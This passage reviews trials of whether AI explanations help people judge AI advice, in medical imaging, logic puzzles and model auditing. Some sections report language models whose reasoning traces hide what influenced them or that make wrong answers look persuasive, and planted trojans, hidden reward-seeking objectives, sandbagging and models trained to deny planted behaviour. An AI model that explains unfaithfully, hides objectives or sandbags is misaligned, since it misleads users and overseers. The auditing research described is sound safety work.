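Kayser and colleagues then looked at the quality of each explanation. Three radiologists had rated, from 1 to 7, how much of its content was medically correct, but not how faithful it was to the model. A good explanation for a correct suggestion should help, and so should a poor explanation for a wrong suggestion, because it makes the mistake easier to notice. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped clinicians see the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs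 but gave convincing explanations, and more participants agreed with it.

When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, a heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When they didn't match, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heatmap alone than with no explanation. It was 3.9 points lower with both a heatmap and text, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

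These opposite effects help explain why the overall average showed no effect. They also make that average hard to apply to a hospital, because it depends on the mix of cases. Kayser and colleagues chose cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. A system whose explanations are usually worse when its advice is worse might help on average, while one that gives convincing explanations for wrong advice might do harm.

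The explanations also took time to read. Participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation, 40 with a heatmap, and 43 with text, whether alone or with a heatmap. They had more reason to read carefully than most clinicians, since the best fifth earned double pay and everyone had to rate the explanation's usefulness after each case. Ordinary users might read less carefully, so the explanations might help or harm their performance less.

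### Brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a larger trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, which highlighted the opposite worry, that clinicians reject good advice. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

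According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who is right 75% of the time unaided would then be right about 85% of the time. But this comparison has the same weakness as the anaesthetists' trial, because it combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations. It also covers only correct advice, so copying the AI would have produced an even larger gain. In the comparison Yesil reports between annotated and plain predictions, clinicians rated the annotated ones slightly more useful.

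*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar limitation. Its pilot included only cases where the advice was correct, so it can't show whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad.

The brain-scan trial's main finding is that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a preprint that appears to describe the same trial, takes its title from this finding. The finding partly reflects the AI's 80% accuracy, which gave clinicians four chances to reject correct advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. As an invented example, suppose a clinician rejects 15% of correct advice and accepts 40% of wrong advice. In 100 scans, she makes 12 mistakes by rejecting correct advice and 8 by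 accepting wrong advice, even though she is far more likely to make a mistake on a scan where the AI is wrong.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a smaller study that isolates the effect of the heatmap. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction made a significant difference, but the heatmap added less than a point, which could be chance.

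HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes another trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, with no explanation. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view, so the research suggests asking them to commit to an initial diagnosis first.

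### Why heatmaps helped in some trials

One possible reason for the mixed results is that people can verify some heatmaps by eye. A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether the component is there, without knowing how the AI works. But a reader who looks straight at a shadow on an X-ray may still not know whether it is a lesion. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, looking at the highlighted area did not help with the diagnosis, because the heatmap highlighted bones, which do not show whether a patient has pneumonia. Clinicians could only use the heatmap to judge the model, and then had to make the diagnosis themselves. Similarly, the fraud analysts could confirm that an account was new but not that this made the payment fraudulent.

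If heatmaps help because people can check the highlighted spot, they should also help people with no experience of circuit boards. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points for the factory workers. They had argued that explanations work because experts can compare them with what they know. The online workers had little such knowledge, but they could compare the heatmaps with the reference picture.

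There is also evidence against this account. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study of AI tools for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays, in which maps showing the location of suspected nodules did not improve performance. Heatmaps did help Senoner and colleagues' radiologists on a similar task. Nodules may be too ambiguous for a second look to resolve, but then the radiologists' gain needs another explanation.

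The quality of the model could explain why heatmaps helped the radiologists. The AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays, but radiologists who saw only its score rejected 28% of its correct advice. They had a lot to gain from agreeing with it more, and radiologists who saw heatmaps did agree with it more. This would also explain why the heatmaps didn't improve the detection of lesions. The AI found only five of the seven X-rays with lesions, and the radiologists were already better than the AI at finding them. But a good model isn't sufficient, since the neurosurgeons benefited from the AI's predictions and gained almost nothing more from the heatmap.

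A further possibility is that heatmaps help when they look wrong in the cases where the advice is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect:

odds that the advice is right, given a bad-looking heatmap = prior odds × P(looks bad | advice right) / P(looks bad | advice wrong)

Suppose that heatmaps look bad for 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, as in Kayser and colleagues' study, the odds that its advice is right start at 7:3, and a bad-looking heatmap cuts them to 7:9. The advice is then more likely wrong than right, and the clinician should trust her own reading. If the model is right 97.5% of the time, like the one in the factory, the odds fall from 39:1 to 13:1. The advice is still right 93% of the time, so someone who rejected it whenever the heatmap looked bad would make more mistakes. A bad-looking heatmap can therefore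 be a useful warning when the model is mediocre, but it is a poor reason to reject an excellent model's advice unless the user can check the highlighted spot directly.

Kayser and colleagues' results fit this account, since their participants did better with heatmaps when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Jabbour and colleagues' results show that a visible flaw in the explanation is not enough to make people discount the advice. Any clinician could in principle have recognised the biased models' heatmaps as irrelevant, and a reader who applied Bayes' rule would have discounted the advice heavily, but the clinicians mostly did not use this information. Unlike Jabbour and colleagues, Kayser and colleagues asked after every case how far the explanation had helped the participant decide whether the AI was right. That question may have taught participants to treat the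 heatmap as evidence about the AI, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had to think of this themselves.

Checking by eye seems the best explanation of the factory result, but none of these trials isolated its effect. A factory could do so by giving the same workers the same kind of score and heatmap for two sets of boards, one with visible defects and one with defects that only an electrical test reveals. If workers gain from checking the highlighted spot, the heatmaps should help with the visible defects and make little difference to the hidden ones. If they gain from trusting an accurate AI more, the heatmaps should help with both.

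## Readers checking a language model's answers with its written explanation

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, either in a short rationale written after the answer or in a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which consists of the steps written before it. Both are output that the network produces in the same way as the answer, whereas researchers derive a sparse autoencoder's features from numbers inside the network. A written explanation can therefore leave out what led the model to its answer.

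*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave biased answers and their traces never mentioned the bias. In the paper's own experiment, researchers inserted invented reasoning into the traces of three models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, so the trace does affect the answer. But when researchers asked the models about this influence, their replies generally didn't acknowledge it.

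An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader. Suppose a model picks option B on a logic question because of a quirk in its training, then writes a valid argument for B. The argument doesn't describe why the model chose B, but a reader can check it and rightly accept the answer. If the correct option is C, a reader who would have chosen C may switch to B after reading an equally fluent argument for B. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models asked to explain wrong answers could make them look right to human readers. A trial measures the net effect of such explanations on people's decisions, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

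### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on what to show people alongside an AI's answer. The participants came from university mailing lists and mostly had scientific or technical backgrounds, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

In the first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completes a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a written rationale, and could change it again. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 when they answered alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81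 after the explanation.

The explanation therefore seems to have made people more confident but no more accurate. But nobody looked at a puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from extra time to think. People who have already answered twice may also be reluctant to change their minds, which would hide any benefit from the explanation.

The other two experiments randomly assigned people to arms of 20. In one, 100 people each attempted ten hard puzzles with eight options per puzzle. In the other, 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In every arm with an AI, the AI was right on six of the ten items. "Wrong answers corrected" in the table means that the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

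| Cohen and colleagues' results | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: no AI | 24.6% | – | – |
| Puzzles: AI's answer and written explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles: AI's answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and its written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
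| LSAT: AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The table omits two puzzle arms, one with the AI's answer alone and one with a heatmap. All four puzzle arms with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

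### A striking pair of percentages

The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, argued that fluent explanations make people rely on AI without improving their decisions. Its most memorable evidence was the low correction rate of 16.2%. SmarterArticles reports that an August 2026 revision changed the title and removed the word "persuasion". The percentages stayed the same, but the revised paper states that correction rates did not differ significantly across the four puzzle arms with AI help (p = 0.055).

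Both percentages come from small counts. Each arm had 20 people who each faced four wrong answers, which gave 80 chances to correct the AI. People with the written explanation corrected 13 of the wrong answers, and people with probabilities corrected 30. If all 160 answers were independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.002). But the answers came from only 40 people, and a few good puzzle solvers in one arm could account for several of the extra corrections. These arms also had the lowest and highest correction rates of the four, and comparing the extremes after seeing the results exaggerates the difference.

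Cohen and colleagues' test compares all four arms at once. If the arms did not really differ, chance would produce a spread at least this large about one time in 18. That is slightly above the usual 5% threshold and far above the 0.5% that the 2026 guidelines for AI trials recommend for new claims. The trial was too small to show whether the written explanations did harm, and SmarterArticles notes that the researchers did no power analysis beforehand to find out how many people they needed.

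The most serious problem with the comparison is that the two arms used different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the answers and explanations in one arm, while an image network called DCNet supplied the answers and probabilities in the other. SmarterArticles mentions only the swap of the explanation for "a bare number". The researchers also chose ten puzzles separately for each arm to get six right answers and four wrong ones, so people in the two arms faced different mistakes, and perhaps harder or easier puzzles. If Claude's wrong answers were more plausible than DCNet's, people would have corrected fewer of them even without an explanation. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, and a larger sample wouldn't either, because the AI and the puzzles differ between the arms no matter who is assigned to each.

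Participants saw a probability for each of the eight options, so someone who doubted the AI's first choice could see its second. The written explanation may not have offered an alternative. To correct the AI, participants had to find the right shape as well as doubt the wrong one, and people working alone found the right shape only about a quarter of the time.

The revision also changed the description of selective automation, a policy that accepts the AI's answer if its top probability exceeds the next by more than ten percentage points and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The earlier text presented the policy's 69.5% accuracy as the highest in the puzzle study. The revised text describes it as a benchmark that the researchers calculated from the probability arm's answers; no participant worked under the policy.

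### Why the LSAT explanations did so well

The LSAT experiment's result was the opposite of the one the paper is known for. People with the language model's explanation scored 24 points higher than people with only its answer, and they were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. The same system, ChatGPT-5, supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities, so this comparison does not have the puzzle study's main flaw.

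About two-thirds of the gain, 16 points, came from accepting more correct answers. People who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of its correct ones, so there was a lot of room to improve. The other eight points came from correcting mistakes, but the evidence for this part is uncertain. The paper prints the same test statistic (H = 22.30) for correction rates and overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. The error is likely in the figure for correction rates, because their spread was about the same in the LSAT experiment (20 points) as in the puzzle experiment (21 points), where the statistic was only 7.59.

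The wording of the prompt may explain some of the benefit. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option and for its confidence in each, and showed the explanations unedited. Readers seem to have received a short comparison of all four options, where they could find a reason for the right one even when the AI chose another. Explanations that gave reasons only for the AI's choice might have helped less.

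A much larger trial, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), had a less favourable result. It randomised 559 people to three arms and gave them ten LSAT-style problems. One arm saw only the AI's answer, one saw the full reasoning trace before the answer, and one saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. The summaries raised trust but not performance. Full traces from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, made performance worse. Participants in every arm overestimated how well they had done.

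Notes on each option are a different kind of text from a reasoning trace, so the two trials do not strictly contradict each other. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that raw traces from the reasoning model R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to understand and the most demanding to read. Still, Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people per arm, while Fernandes and colleagues had roughly 186. A 24-point gain in such a small trial needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, especially as the expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier LSAT experiment, helped much less.

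### Six layouts for the same reasoning

If written reasoning can help or hurt, its layout may matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, all produced by GPT-5:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- plain steps, which the model writes when told to think step by step
- a majority vote, where the model reasons five times and the reader sees how many attempts agreed
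- a plan, followed by the steps that carry it out
- a series of sub-questions, each answered in turn
- a template from earlier problems, applied to the new one

The 50 participants came from courses that the principal investigator taught. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. The problem was an arithmetic question, a factual question or a logic puzzle. Some versions were correct, and the researchers had planted a single error in the others. Participants had to pick the faulty step, answer "no error", or say that they couldn't tell.

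| Lim and colleagues' results | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors missed | Right step, of those who picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 people | 3 of 24 | 1 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain steps | 11 people | 2 of 26 | 2 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Majority vote | 0 people | 13 of 104 | 3 of 46 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then steps | 13 people | 5 of 26 | 1 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
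| Sub-questions | 11 people | 5 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
| Template | 7 people | 4 of 23 | 1 of 27 | 12 of 23 |

The remaining five people saw no difference between the formats. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with plans and sub-questions but check plain steps better. They stress that false alarms were almost three times as common with sub-questions as with plain steps (20.8% against 7.7%, or five people against two). By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The false alarms also include people who answered that they couldn't tell, which may just be an honest answer on a difficult problem.

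People noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every format, so missed errors do not distinguish the formats. The rate may be this high because people saw the same problem six times and could compare a flawed version with a sound one, whereas a reader outside an experiment usually gets one version.

The better evidence is on how well people located the error. Of those who picked a step, 21 of 22 found the right one among plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 when a plan came first. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. People preferred the format with a plan, though by only two votes. But the planted errors may not have been equally easy to find. None of the 12 people who found the right step in a planned solution could name the type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it among plain steps. Errors in the planned solutions may have been subtler, or the researchers' labels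 may have fitted them badly.

The ranking also depends on the reader's task. The sub-question format produced many false alarms but was nearly as good as plain steps for finding the error, so someone who must repair a faulty calculation might reasonably prefer it. The experiment only compared formats for finding errors in a text, so it can't show whether people judge an AI's answers better with written reasoning than without it.

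### Explanations that point to evidence

A written explanation is hardest to use when the reader has nothing to check it against. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition, where no passage they could reread would settle whether a project deserved to win. Some evaluators worked alone, some had a language model's recommendations, and some had the same recommendations with a written explanation. The recommendations improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the advice more often and challenge wrong advice less, but did not improve outcomes.

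The pattern is similar in medicine, where a student may not know enough to dispute a plausible explanation of a diagnosis. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 257 medical students and found that explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Some small studies report a benefit that is hard to attribute to the explanation. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were about 29% more accurate on 12 questions when they had a language model's explanations. But an explanation usually reveals the model's answer, so the gain may come from seeing that answer.

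*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) has a more convincing positive result. Its crowdsourced experiments tested a chatbot that makes claims about data, such as records of events in order. Some participants saw citations linking each claim to the analysis steps and results behind it. They rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation did. An explanation that merely persuaded people would have raised both ratings. Citations also helped people identify incorrect claims better than the program code behind the analysis did. The experiments did not measure what people would have done with the claims.

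The same paper cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources made people rely more on a language model's correct answers and less on its incorrect ones. Readers can open a source or inspect an analysis step without knowing whether what the model says about itself is true. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes a fact-checking experiment, participants considered the evidence behind the AI's output most important, whether or not they also had an explanation.

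## People searching for a planted flaw in a model

Some people use interpretability tools to judge the model itself rather than a payment or a patient. An engineer about to release a model, for example, wants to know whether it relies on something it shouldn't. Her work is hard to score because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws. If she reports no flaws, she may have missed one, or the model may have none.

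Researchers get around this by planting a flaw, so that they know the right answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. The network learned to treat the tag as a sign of youth. To confirm this, the researchers took untagged X-rays that the network had put in an older group, added the tag, and measured how often the network changed its answer:

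spurious score = P(network picks the tagged group after the tag is added | it picked another group before)

They called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal they tested.

Because researchers know what the planted flaw is, they can give a tool to some people and not others, then count how many in each group find it. The comparison is less informative if people get strong hints about what to look for, or if the planted flaw is easier to find than a natural one.

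### Synthetic animals with known biases

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people find a model's biases better than just looking at its inputs and outputs. The study used two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs pulled in toward the middle of its body, while Stretchy has them pushed out. Because the animals were invented, participants had no prior knowledge of them and could learn the task in minutes.

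Some of the animals were ambiguous because their leg position fitted either type. Among these, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network could gain accuracy by using colour. The researchers also gave clear Peekies mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, though block shape added no information beyond what the legs provided. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

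After training a network on these images, the researchers measured what it relied on by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the animal's colour flipped 7.1%, and changing the shape of the blocks flipped 3.9%.

Participants had to rate five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The right answer was that legs, colour and shape were relevant, while background and posture were not. Each participant used one of three displays:

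- The baseline display sorted 50 images into five columns by the network's score, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual display showed, in each row, one animal changing step by step until the network's answer switched.
- The concept display grouped images by patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's activations, and highlighted the matching region of each image.

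Sixt and colleagues pre-registered two studies. For the first, they recruited 50 people and used only the baseline, to check that the task left room for improvement. Of the 43 people they kept, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did. In the second study, they randomly assigned 240 new people to the three displays and kept 192.

| Correct ratings in the second study | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
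|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, people did not do significantly better with counterfactuals than with the baseline (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped them recognise the role of the legs and of colour, but made them worse at judging the background. The researchers did not pre-register these comparisons by attribute, but they corrected them for multiple testing.

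The background errors arose because the method, when it altered an animal, also changed the background very slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one people looked closely enough to mention this change, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

People who saw concepts scored 32%, which is less than they would have scored by calling all five attributes relevant (60%) or all irrelevant (40%). This suggests that the display misled them. The highlighted region often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether it referred to colour, shape or legs.

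The researchers excluded people after random assignment if their written answers suggested they had copied text or badly misunderstood the task, which is a weakness of the study. This removed 18 people from the counterfactual arm, 21 from the concept arm and only 9 from the baseline arm. The excluded people would probably have scored poorly, so the counterfactual results may look slightly better than they should. The exclusions can't explain why the concept arm came last, because that arm lost the most people.

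Deciding which answers were right also took judgement. Changing how far an animal bent flipped 3.6% of the network's predictions, almost as many as changing the shape of the animal's blocks. Sixt and colleagues count posture as irrelevant because these changes did not move the network's score in a consistent direction. That definition is sensible, but a participant who rated posture as relevant was not entirely wrong about the network.

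The best feature of the design is its baseline, which is sorting images by the model's output. Anyone who can run a model can do this, so an explanation method has to beat it to be worth using. Sixt and colleagues argue that people often find real biases by inspecting a model's output, and cite the users who discovered that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

### Recognising an image trigger

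Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans, which are flaws that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present in its input. Four were triggered by small patches such as a smiley emoji, four by visual styles such as wood grain, and the other four by ordinary objects. For example, they trained an image classifier to answer "cicada" when a picture contained a fork, and it did so about 31% of the time.

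An attribution heatmap can only highlight a trigger in an image that contains it, and someone looking for an unknown trigger may have no such image. Even when Casper and colleagues supplied images with the trigger, most of the 16 attribution methods they tried struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. They therefore focused on tools that generate images designed to push the network toward a chosen answer. If the images generated for "cicada" look like forks, a person may guess that forks are the trigger.

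The study compared nine such tools, two of them new. For each trojan, participants saw ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together.

With the best tool, people chose the right trigger 49% of the time. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% must have recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 1/8 ≈ 0.49. Images that showed what activated individual neurons inside the network helped less than images aimed at the network's final answer. No tool reliably revealed the style triggers. Combining all nine tools worked best on average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

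The experiment had no arm without images. Its only baseline was the 12.5% that people would score by guessing, but they might score differently with a useless tool. Casper and colleagues suspect that some meaningless images happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. A better control would be images made by the same tool from a copy of the network without the trojan. If people still chose the fork, their choice wouldn't be evidence that the tool had revealed the trojan. Casper and colleagues also report keeping the groups separate, but don't report assigning people to them at random, so differences between tools could partly reflect differences between groups.

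The task was easier than real debugging in two further ways. The researchers aimed the tools at the answer each trojan produced, whereas an engineer wouldn't know which of the classifier's 1,000 possible answers to investigate. Participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list, while an engineer would have to think of it.

A later contest came closer to real debugging. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) invited researchers to beat the 49% record and to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any means. One team beat the record. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. The entrants were experts who developed their own tools, so the contest shows that such triggers can be found, but not how much a tool would help an ordinary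 engineer.

Both entries that found every trigger compared the altered network with a normal one. This helps a lot because any difference between the two is a likely trigger. An engineer looking for a flaw that nobody planted usually has no copy of her model known to be free of it.

### Searching without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues tested directly how much a hint matters. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told a randomly chosen subset which signals a model might wrongly rely on. Participants then rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), how likely they were to recommend a model that classified dog breeds. Some models were normal and others relied on a planted signal.

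The study compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Median recommendation | Normal model, no hint | Flawed model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Flawed model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
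| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who were given a hint and used TCAV conclusively rejected the flawed models.

The results look somewhat better when judged by whether explanations helped at all. Without a hint, all three explanations lowered the median rating of flawed models from 4 to 3, and the paper marks the drops as statistically significant. People with influence functions were equally wary of normal models, so these explanations seem only to have made people more suspicious in general. But people with SmoothGrad or TCAV still gave normal models a median of 4, which suggests that they noticed something about the flawed ones. Even so, a median rating of 3 would not stop a company from releasing a flawed model.

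A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a flaw. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 4 could therefore come from someone who missed the flaw or from someone who noticed it and didn't mind. Asking participants to name the flaw would have distinguished these cases.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an earlier experiment that used the same kind of rating. The researchers put every dog in front of a bamboo forest and every bird in front of the sky, so that the network could rely on the background. The median rating was 2 with two heatmap methods and 3 with another, but some people still recommended the flawed model. The lower ratings may overstate how well heatmaps work. Sixt and colleagues argue that animals pasted onto new backgrounds look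 artificial enough to make people suspect the background anyway.

A hint matters partly because it tells people which images to examine. If a network relies on a hospital tag, its heatmap for a tagged X-ray will probably highlight the tag. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged X-rays. The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did not conclusively distinguish flawed models from normal ones on those images. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when a normal network was ignoring it, so an engineer who examined tagged X-rays could easily mistake a normal network for a flawed one.

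### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws stand in for the natural flaws that people will have to find in practice. This works only if a tool helps about as much with planted flaws as with natural ones. Casper and colleagues doubt that it does for their own trojans, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, which may make it much easier to find than a natural flaw.

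The problem is better documented for language models. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of humans. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training shifts the model's activations even on unrelated text. For instance, comparing a model's activations before and after training on false facts about baking can bring up words about cooking, even when the model is reading text unrelated to food.

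An AI investigator that saw these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Because the traces are visible only to someone who can look inside the model, they exaggerate the benefit of interpretability tools. A flaw that was easier for both arms of a trial to find would be less of a problem, since the measured uplift might still be about right.

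Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that results still depended heavily on the method used to plant the behaviour. They trained small language models to treat false claims about cakes as true, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. For each behaviour they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

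Four interpretability techniques gave widely varying results on these models, even though the models behaved alike. The behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. It was usually much harder to find in a second model trained to imitate the first. Otherwise, no training method made detection consistently easier or harder across behaviours and techniques. The tool that does best in a trial on one set of planted flaws could therefore be beaten on another set that produces the same behaviour.

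Software did the searching in this study, so the results don't show how well people would have done. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also used AI investigators, which uncovered a behaviour more easily when the model had learned it from documents describing it than from examples of it.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit to the planted behaviour, whereas a model that picks up a bias by accident has had no such training. A trial with planted flaws therefore may not give an upper limit on what a tool can do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether the uplift measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

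One response is to make planted flaws more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's activations and written reasoning still look natural after it has been trained to have the flaw. Another would be to use older models whose natural flaws have since been discovered, and recruit participants who haven't heard of those flaws. Researchers would then know the right answer without planting anything, although these models might have other flaws that nobody has found yet.

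### An auditing game with human teams

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group, the auditors, tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four teams of human auditors. The planted flaw was a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the separate model that scores a language model's answers during training. A language model with this objective gives whatever answers it predicts will score well, whether or not they help the user.

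According to Szablewski and colleagues, teams identified the objective by checking which sparse autoencoder features were active. That is encouraging, since the auditors had no list of possible flaws to choose from. But sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the same work with a technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's side of a conversation. This technique doesn't require looking at the model's internals.

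The game shows that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't measure how much interpretability tools helped them, because the teams that had the tools also had access to the model's weights and training data. A team could find documents in the training data that reveal the objective, and then use the autoencoder only to confirm its suspicion. Such a team might have succeeded just as well without the autoencoder.

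Four teams are also too few to rule out chance. Suppose researchers had randomly given the tools to two of the four teams, and only those two succeeded. There are six ways to choose two teams out of four, so this result would occur one time in six even if the tools made no difference. With three teams in one arm and one in the other, the equivalent result would occur one time in four. Both probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so no result from four teams could meet it.

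Planting the objective through documents may have made it easier for the human teams to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted behaviours through documents, a method they say was inspired by Marks and colleagues, and their AI investigators found the resulting models easiest to audit.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a later game that included models with no planted flaw as well as flawed ones. Only one team of auditors took part, so the researchers could not estimate how reliably auditors succeed. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned human auditors of a language model to work with or without interpretability tools.

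### Arms that would isolate the tools

A trial would have to vary interpretability tools separately from everything else to measure what they add. The simplest suitable design has four arms. All auditors can chat with the model and train it further. Half of them, chosen at random, can also search its training data, and half of each group get the interpretability tools. The invented results below illustrate why the trial needs all four arms.

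| What auditors have (invented results) | Flaw found |
|---|---|
| Basic access | 30% |
| Basic access and training data | 70% |
| Basic access and interpretability tools | 60% |
| Basic access, training data and interpretability tools | 72% |

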